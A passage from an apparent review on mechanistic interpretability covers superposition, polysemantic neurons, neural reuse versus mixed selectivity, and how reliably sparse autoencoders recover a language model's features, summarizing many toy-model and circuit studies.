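Earlier papers had speculated about superposition, and Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate it. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Each feature in their artificial data was absent with a set probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. If x is the list of strengths and the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, the network computes

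h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU is the rectifier and b is a set of learned offsets. Training reduces the loss

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more.

The results depended on how sparse the features were. When a network had two dimensions for five features and the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

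The networks needed the rectifier to represent more features than they had dimensions. In a similar experiment with twenty features and five dimensions, networks without a rectifier always represented only the five most important features, however sparse the data were. Elhage and colleagues explain that representing another feature lowers the loss but also causes interference, which raises it. Without a rectifier, the increase is always at least as large as the decrease.

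In these networks, the axes of the hidden layer were no different from any other directions. Rotating the activations and adjusting the weights to match would leave the output unchanged. Neurons in real networks usually apply an activation function, such as a rectifier, to each axis separately. This gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons. To study this, they added a rectifier to a hidden layer of five neurons and trained the network on ten features.

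| How often each feature was present | What the best network learned |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron represented one feature |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two shared three features |
| 5% to 8% | All five neurons shared eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature had its own pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row each feature has its own pair and each neuron helps represent four features. The same kind of network can therefore have neurons that each respond to one feature or polysemantic ones, depending on the data.

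The table shows only the best of 1,000 networks trained at each level of sparsity, although Elhage and colleagues say that typical ones were often similar. They also say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Some details vary even among toy models. The change from clean to polysemantic neurons looked abrupt to Elhage and colleagues, but *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found a smooth transition. It also found that adding neurons increased the number that represented a single feature, but their share of the total was highest when there was one neuron per feature.

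### Causes other than a shortage of neurons

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere, and a later layer can recover each one exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap between feature directions rather than by how neurons respond.

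This mismatch can occur because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the architecture determines the axes while training determines the feature directions. It is especially likely in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No activation function acts on the axes there, so there is no particular reason to expect features to line up with them.

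Chance is another possible cause. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks that had enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random weights at the start of training can happen to assign several features to the same neuron. They found that training can then strengthen this overlap because of either noise in the neurons or regularization, a penalty added to the loss. If the features rarely occur together, the overlap may raise the loss too little for training to remove it.

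Polysemantic neurons may also protect a network against losing information. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, consider dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction D of the neurons in each layer. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry. If nothing is stored redundantly, about C(1 − D)ᴺ is left after N layers. With a redundant code that lets later layers correct the losses, about C(1 − D) is left. For five layers and 20% dropout, about 33% of the information is left without redundancy and 80% with it.

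Marshall and Kirchner trained a network and found that its information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, as it would without redundancy. A redundant code spreads each feature across several neurons, which makes each neuron less likely to represent only one feature. But a network with plenty of neurons could keep several copies of each single-feature neuron instead. Redundancy therefore explains polysemantic neurons best when neurons are also scarce.

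These causes are compatible, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents chance as a cause in addition to superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. To establish that a layer uses superposition, a researcher would have to show that its feature directions overlap and that the features can still be recovered. This is simple in toy models, where the researcher chose the features, but a language model's features are unknown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

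### Are directions the right parts?

Black and colleagues found that scaling up a layer's activations can change how a network classifies an image, even though their direction stays the same. When they did this for a picture of a cougar, the network began to classify it as a cheetah. Larger activations can push neurons in later layers across the threshold where their rectifiers switch on or off. If a feature is a direction, scaling should make it stronger without changing its meaning, and this result shows that that does not always hold.

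Black and colleagues propose a different part, based on these thresholds. Each neuron with a rectifier divides the space of possible activations into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Many neurons cut the space into a huge number of flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same neurons are always on, so the later layers apply a single linear operation to everything in it. A direction therefore has the same effect throughout a polytope but may have a different effect outside it. The proposed part is a group of neighbouring polytopes that transform activations in similar ways.

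In tests of the polytope proposal on InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups of nearby activations had a single meaning, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. This is weak support for polytopes, because similar inputs will probably lie close together whatever the right parts are. Most of the directions extracted from GPT-2 also had a single meaning, which favours the simpler account that the parts are directions.

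Another test supported the proposal more clearly. Polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but only after training. The difference was small, though statistically significant. The proposal was less successful at predicting when scaling would change the network's answer, since many changes occurred where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes are worth the extra complexity.

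If they are right, a label for a direction would have to specify where in the space it applies, much as Klein's labels for brain regions specify a context. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes other exceptions to the simple account, in which interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Shi and colleagues mention quantities that vary along curved surfaces, but say the evidence does not show how common such features are.

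### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

Even if most features are directions, researchers cannot identify those directions just by inspecting a trained network. They can try to estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of a layer in the first network from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary has several times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, but only a few should be active for any one input.

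The encoder takes an activation h and calculates how strongly each entry is active:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, a column of the matrix W_out, by its strength and adds the results:

ĥ = W_out z

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, weighted by λ. Counting the active entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so the training procedure could not use it to determine which way to adjust the weights.

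The autoencoder could reduce the penalty on strength without using fewer entries by making every strength tiny and every direction very long, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features that are present. If one entry should have strength 1, the loss at strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder would set the strength to 0.9. This is one reason researchers have developed variants that enforce sparsity in other ways.

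In the triangle example, a successful sparse autoencoder would turn the activations of two polysemantic neurons into three entries, one each for "cat", "car" and "tree". The autoencoder would not name the entries, so a researcher or an automated system would have to examine the inputs that activate each one most and write a description.

The early studies were encouraging. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Bricken and colleagues (2023), Cunningham and colleagues (2024) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) took the method from small models to ones with billions of weights, eventually producing millions of features. Many of these features were much closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons were, and changing some of them changed the model's behaviour.

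These results suggest that directions are often better parts to label than neurons. They do not prove that the network uses superposition, because these methods can find interpretable directions without it. In the example with two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neurons, there is no superposition, but the directions would still be easier to interpret than the neurons.

The entries of a sparse autoencoder can be polysemantic too. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), this happens when features often occur together. In the triangle, the autoencoder could rebuild the activation for a cat and a car by using both entries at strength 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. But the two directions add up to another direction of length 1, so a single "cat and car" entry could rebuild the same activation and add only λ. If the training data often showed cats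 with cars, the autoencoder could lower its loss by learning this combined entry, even if the original network represented the two separately. The learned entries can also change between training runs, which is another reason not to assume that they are the network's own features.

### Keeping the category and changing the part

If superposition explains why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, the researcher who called that neuron "cat" labelled the wrong part of the network, and the category "cat" may be sound. Dividing the neuron, as Fedorenko and her colleagues divided Broca's area, would not help, because the pattern of activity that corresponds to "cat" would extend across many neurons.

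We can test this diagnosis by looking for a direction along which activations are high for many kinds of cat and low for cars. Changing the activation along that direction should affect how the network treats cats but not how it treats cars. If cats and cars instead produced the same activations throughout a layer, the network would have lost the distinction by that point. No choice of parts within the layer would separate them, and an accurate label would have to cover both.

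## Is a polysemantic unit an instance of neural reuse?

A polysemantic neuron and a pluripotent brain region produce similar data, since each is active in situations that people regard as unrelated. Anderson explains the brain's versatility by reuse, in which a circuit does the same low-level work for many tasks. Under superposition, a neuron may respond to both cats and cars only because the network represents more features than it has neurons, and the neuron need not do the same work for both.

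Sharing is therefore an advantage under reuse but a disadvantage under superposition. If Penner-Wilger and Anderson are right about the angular gyrus, calculation benefits from a storage circuit that also serves finger awareness. When one neuron responds to both cats and cars, the sharing doesn't improve the representation of either, and it causes interference.

According to the review *Cognitive Control*, if the brain builds tasks from reusable parts, each part should contribute the same subfunction to every task it belongs to, just as filling a jug with water is the same step in making tea and making coffee. Anderson's thesis also requires that the circuit had one purpose before it acquired others, but training may give a network component several roles at once. Experiments on a finished network can show that one operation serves many tasks, but they can't show which use came first.

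### Neurons, blocks and brain regions

The two cases also differ in scale. A polysemantic neuron is a single unit, but a brain region contains so many nerve cells that it could be active in nine task domains even if each cell served only one.

Some larger parts of a language model are closer in scale to a brain region. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. It also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains thousands of neurons and processes each position separately.

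Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two scales in five language models. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, they looked for the circuit, the set of parts with the most influence on the answer. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across the two, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share none.

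With one method of scoring influence, circuits made of heads and blocks had an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons hardly overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

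Addition and science questions mostly depend on different neurons inside the same blocks, so a researcher who examined only heads and blocks might have concluded that they reuse the same machinery. Anderson's counts of task domains also fell, though less sharply, when he divided the cortex more finely. But the neuron circuits don't describe a task well either, since typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the circuit for the whole task. Circuits also depend on the method used to find them. Two ways of scoring heads and blocks produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23.

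### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Researchers cannot establish reuse from overlap alone; they also have to find out what the shared parts do. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the names task, the prompt describes Matthew and Robert being at school and Robert giving a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the colours task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

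To find the important heads, they ran the model on two inputs with different answers. They then replaced one head's output in one run with its output from the other, and measured the effect on the answer while blocking indirect routes through other heads. Both tasks turned out to involve three steps:

1. Some heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil".
2. Other heads use the repetition to direct a group called mover heads.
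3. The mover heads copy the word they attend to into the answer.

The tasks differ mainly in the second step. In the names task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colours task a different set of heads steers them towards the right colour. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. In Anderson's terms, copying is the mover heads' working, and supplying names and reporting colours are two of their uses.

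GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colours right, although it always chose one of the three colours on offer. The inhibition heads were active during this task, but they attended to all the colours, so they didn't help the model choose between them. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the wrong colours. They did the same to another head, one that makes the model less likely to output whatever that head attends to. With both changes, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

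The higher score is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used their knowledge of the right answer to choose where the heads attended. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, since nobody had altered them directly. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes were predictable from the names circuit. The link between inhibition and copying therefore seems to work the same way for names and colours.

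Li and Subramani object that a shared part may be necessary for almost any task. In one of their models, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. This objection has less force against Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads, identified what the heads did and predicted how they would respond to an intervention. They also point out that the names circuit shares essentially no heads with a circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small.

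Later studies suggest caution in inferring a shared operation from a shared head. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in several tasks may often produce a different output in each. When only the prompt style changed and the task stayed the same, an average of 73% of one class of task-related heads were shared, and they produced the same outputs.

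Different sets of heads can also share a mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined how language models tend to reuse material from the prompt. Searches with different kinds of relation between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component whose effect transferred from one kind of relation to another. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found that the model reused the names circuit for differently worded versions of the prompt, but with extra connections.

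### The same sum in different forms

People who can solve "2 + 5" can also solve "two plus five", so we might expect a language model to use the same parts for both. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on addition and subtraction in numerals and in words. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP units that most influenced the model's answer.

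| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

With an overlap of 0.145, the circuits for numerals and English words share about a quarter of their units. This is far more than chance, since two random selections of 1% would overlap by about 0.005, but most of the units still differ. Models with more overlap in English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. Within a format, models nearly always gave wrong answers to problems that hardly engaged the numeric circuit.

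Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found more evidence of shared machinery in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, which compared ordinary sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama models. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats and tended to respond to the same kind of arithmetic pattern in each, such as results within a certain range. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

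This repair is less informative than the one on the colours task, because Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons only in the later layers, where the answer can already be read from the activations. The researchers may therefore have copied the answer itself into the failed run. The neurons also respond consistently across formats, which is better evidence that they perform the same operation.

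The two studies are compatible because Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons using problems the model had solved, while many attempts at word problems in the other study failed. A model may solve "two plus five" when it converts the words into a form its numeric circuit can use. However, de Varda and colleagues warn that finding the same units in two formats does not show what those units compute.

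In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the computation more directly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and helps determine that the sum ends in 5.

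The same feature is active in text that does not mention addition. One example is a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations in the table lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicts that one starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. Another example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume's year of publication, 1995, is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. These examples all involve the same step of addition, although anyone who sorted them by subject would call the feature polysemantic.

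### Shared patterns in recurrent networks and monkeys

A network can also reuse a pattern of activity that spans multiple units. In a recurrent network, the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied recurrent networks trained on many tasks. The networks used the same dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns in how activity changes, in different tasks and at different stages of a task.

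*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes two tasks that show why this could be useful. In both, the network receives an angle as input, which is then removed. In one task, it has to output the angle after a delay, and in the other, the opposite angle. A single motif that preserves an angle could serve both. Researchers look for such motifs by finding fixed points, which are activity states that don't change while the input stays constant. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* uses a set of 15 tasks to test such methods.

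*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks. Recordings from their nerve cells showed that the same subspaces, or sets of directions in the cells' combined activity, carried relevant information in several tasks, and that each task engaged them differently. This comes closer to showing reuse than a count of active regions does, because the researchers tracked what the activity represented.

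Similar tasks can use different subspaces. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks, each trained on five tasks that involved choosing between options. During the cue that indicated which task to do, four tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, in which the network had to remember options presented one after another, used a nearly perpendicular subspace. Labelling all five tasks "economic choice" would hide this difference.

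### Mixed selectivity

Some nerve cells respond to several things because of mixed selectivity, which is distinct from both reuse and superposition. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to combinations of variables, such as the rule of a task and the colour of a stimulus. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term mixed selectivity for this in 2013. Its main advantage comes only from nonlinear mixtures, in which the response to a combination differs from the sum of the separate responses.

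For example, suppose a monkey gets a reward after a green square or a blue diamond, but not after a blue square or a green diamond. The table shows four invented cells.

| Stimulus | Green cell | Diamond cell | Linear mixture | Nonlinear mixture | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Green square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Blue diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Green diamond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |

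A linear readout multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. With only the green and diamond cells, at weights g and d, the totals are g and d for the two rewarded stimuli, and 0 and g + d for the others. Both pairs add up to g + d, so the rewarded totals cannot both be above a threshold that the unrewarded totals are both below. The linear mixture does not help, because its activity is just the sum of the first two cells. With the nonlinear cell, the readout can calculate

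green + diamond − 2 × nonlinear mixture

which is 1 for the rewarded stimuli and 0 for the others.

The nonlinear cell adds a dimension because its activity is not a weighted sum of the activity of the green and diamond cells. There are 16 ways to sort four stimuli into two groups. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the green and diamond cells alone, and all 16 with the nonlinear cell. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes how Rigotti and colleagues found this kind of advantage in monkeys performing a memory task. The activity had more dimensions when cells were tuned to nonlinear mixtures, and the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

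This example isn't superposition, because superposition compresses many features into fewer dimensions, and here three cells represent two variables. The third cell makes a combination of the variables easier to read. According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, mixed selectivity also lets later cells read each variable with little interference from the others. The example isn't neural reuse either, because the advantage arises within one task and doesn't depend on the cell performing the same operation in another.

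The number of dimensions can change with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the dimensionality of prefrontal activity fell as two macaques learned a task with the same kind of rule about colours and shapes. An animal that needs only one way of sorting the stimuli may not need a code that supports every way of sorting them.

Artificial networks can also develop mixed selectivity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that, in a recurrent network trained to make decisions about colour or motion, about 21.6% of units responded to both the rule and the stimulus. This figure includes any unit whose response varied with both, so it does not show whether the mixing was nonlinear.

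### Tests for four explanations

Disabling a part that responds in two unrelated tasks may impair both, whatever the reason it responds in both. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish causal relevance (whether changing a part affects behaviour) from causal role (what the part does). To identify the role, researchers should state which operation they think the part performs and predict which later activity will change and which will not. The table applies this idea to four possible explanations.

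| Explanation | Splitting the part | Intervening on it | Tracing the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse measurement | Smaller pieces each serve one task | Changing one piece affects only its own task | The pieces influence different later parts |
| Superposition | Directions across many units separate the features | Changing one direction affects one feature, while changing the unit affects several | Later parts read the features separately, with some interference |
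| One operation with many uses | No split separates the tasks | Changing the result of the operation alters every task as the operation predicts | Different tasks use the same intermediate result |
| An operation that changes with context | No fixed split separates the tasks | A rule fitted in one context fails in another | The part passes on a different kind of result in each context |

Testing for nonlinear mixed selectivity also requires comparing a cell's response to a green diamond with the sum of its responses to green and to diamonds. If they differ, a description that lists only color and shape leaves out what the cell contributes by combining them.

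The tests can go wrong in several ways. Two tasks may engage the same parts only because their inputs look alike. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) controls for this by including arithmetic expressions that the model does not have to calculate. Interventions can also affect more than their target. Hu and colleagues cite a brain region in zebra finches that seems essential for singing when researchers suddenly silence it, yet birds recover their song after the region is permanently damaged. In language models, later parts sometimes compensate for a disabled attention head, so a weak effect does not prove that the head did not contribute to the task.

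It is harder to distinguish one operation with many uses from an operation that changes with context. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave two models three numbered facts about which points in a diagram were connected. Some prompts asked whether the connection in the first fact was present, and others asked about the connection in the second. Without changing the prompt, they then altered early activations to resemble those produced by the other question. Both models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

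Two later attention heads also switched from responding mainly to fact 1 to responding mainly to fact 2. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of their response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points. Whether their operation changed with context depends on whether the question counts as part of that context or as an input to the heads. If it is an input, perhaps each head always performs the same operation, retrieving whichever fact the question requires, and only that input changed.

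Burnston's stricter test is whether a model fitted in one context also predicts responses in another. Mohapatra and Bassett ran a similar test on the influence of one head on the other. They estimated this influence separately before and after altering the early activations, then used the estimates to predict the effect of a new change. In Gemma, the estimate from the matching condition gave 53.6% less prediction error than the average of the two estimates. In Qwen3-14B, it gave only 5.0% less, so a single estimate for both conditions was almost as good. These figures concern the connection between the two heads, so the first head could perform the same operation throughout while the second responded to it differently.

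### Testing the addition feature

The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku passes the intervention test in one context. In the reference to *Polymer*, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 as the new sum does. We would have no reason to expect that digit if references and sums shared the feature but not an operation.

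The downstream effects also suggest one operation with many uses. Five of the features involved in the reference were recognizable from simple sums, and they worked with features that represent when the journal was founded. Suppressing the addition feature affected the predicted year mainly through later features that represent the sum, as researchers would expect from an intermediate result.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" push it towards answering "9", but they also activate later features that use 9 to reach 27. The "4 + 5" features supply the same result here as in a simple sum, and the context determines what later parts of the model do with it. Researchers need to trace these effects because someone who looked only at the answer might conclude that the "4 + 5" features do something different in the two cases.

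The splitting test is less conclusive. The feature comes from the second network, which might have combined two directions that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps separate, one for sums and one for references. If researchers found these directions and could change one use without affecting the other, coarse measurement would be a better explanation. They should also repeat the replacement in the astronomical table, where Lindsey and colleagues report only that the feature is active. The evidence is also selective, because the published examples are successes and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

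The neurons that carry the "6 + 9" feature may not pass every test for reuse, even if the feature does. One of these neurons may also help to represent something unrelated to addition. Its mixed responses would then result from superposition, even though the "6 + 9" feature is reused in sums, tables and references.

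## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's own categories?

The "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a dictionary of features that a separate network learned. Another training run or a larger dictionary might have produced a different set of features. To call the feature one of the model's own categories, we need to know how much such dictionaries reflect the model and how much they reflect the procedure that built them.

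In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", and argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not its natural parts. Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative. They appeal to anyone who wants to revise an ontology because each one learns a dictionary whose entries people describe only after training, so it might contain categories that no person had thought of. Ideally, each entry would correspond to one feature that the network represents and uses, and the dictionary would list all such features.

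If this is right, independent training runs should find the same entries, and enlarging the dictionary beyond some size should not produce different ones. Changing the strength of an entry should change the behaviour its description leads us to expect, and little else. A description of the network in terms of these entries should also predict its behaviour on new inputs. Changing a single entry can have the expected effect, as it did with the "6 + 9" feature, even if the dictionary is incomplete or another training run would produce a different one.

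### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members cannot be divided further. They compared eight sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

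Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the smaller autoencoder then rebuilt activations more accurately, the entry had supplied missing information. If accuracy fell, the smaller dictionary already had something similar, which was now being counted twice. They could roughly predict the outcome from cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, an entry usually helped if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 45 degrees.

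By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". This is not very surprising, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. If larger dictionaries only filled the gaps, that would not undermine the hope.

However, larger dictionaries also described the same information differently. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. Training favours the nine entries because fewer are active at once, whether or not the network treats blue squares as a category. It could favour a combined "cat and car" entry for the same reason.

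To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their large GPT-2 dictionaries. This second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The entries for the Albert Einstein direction included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the entries that made up a direction, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

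The pieces are therefore informative, but they captured only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of "Einstein" is missing from its parts. The direction could also resemble "science" because later layers process Einstein and other scientists similarly, even if the network never builds its representation of Einstein from those pieces. The result is good evidence that entries in large dictionaries often have parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the network's basic categories, because the method that found them also favors short descriptions.

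### Splitting and absorption

Researchers use the term feature splitting when a larger dictionary replaces a broad entry with several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an entry that Bricken and colleagues found for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it became three entries: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes text. The network may well represent both the broad category and the narrow ones. But whether the dictionary has one entry here or three depends on its size, which the researcher chose before training.

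Feature absorption is more misleading, because the entry looks right until someone checks the cases it misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied categories defined by a word's first letter, whose correct members are easy to list. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had an entry that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". An entry for variants of "short" was active instead.

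The penalty on strength explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t a perpendicular direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short", both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then s + t, which has length √2. The autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

| Active entries | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One entry in the direction s + t | √2 | 1.41λ |

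Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the single entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The general entry can stay inactive on "short" because the specific one has absorbed its direction. The advantage is even simpler in autoencoders that limit the number of active entries, since one entry replaces two.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with two interventions. Switching off the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. After they removed the part of the entry that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching the entry off had no significant effect. So the model did use the category "starts with S" for this word, but the dictionary included it in the "short" entry.

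The exception for "short" comes from the way autoencoders are trained, not from the model. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. In a toy experiment with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another, as "short" can occur only with "starts with S". Many ordinary categories are related in this way. For example, every dog is an animal.

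### Training the autoencoder again

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights, which depend on a number the researcher sets, called the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on the same MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They then matched each entry in one autoencoder with an entry in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

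Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of the dictionary's roughly 131,000 entries were shared. Among nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It was paired with an entry from an autoencoder trained with another seed, which was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. The two entries had a similarity of 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the country-name category.

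Earlier results were more favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to changes in the seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of entries shared between seeds. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on how strongly entries were active. Many newer autoencoders instead use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that entries depended more on the seed with TopK and with larger dictionaries, and less with longer training.

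In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for every entry of one autoencoder in the other 95. The average entry reappeared in about 75% of them. This is well above the 42% for Pythia, but these dictionaries were half the size and the matching rule was looser, because it compared only decoder directions.

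Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares of stable and unstable entries depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity.

| Method of enforcing sparsity | Entries active at once | Variation captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
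| Learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable method was the least accurate at rebuilding activations, so choosing it would not fully solve the problem. More training did not remove the unstable entries either. In the TopK setting, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

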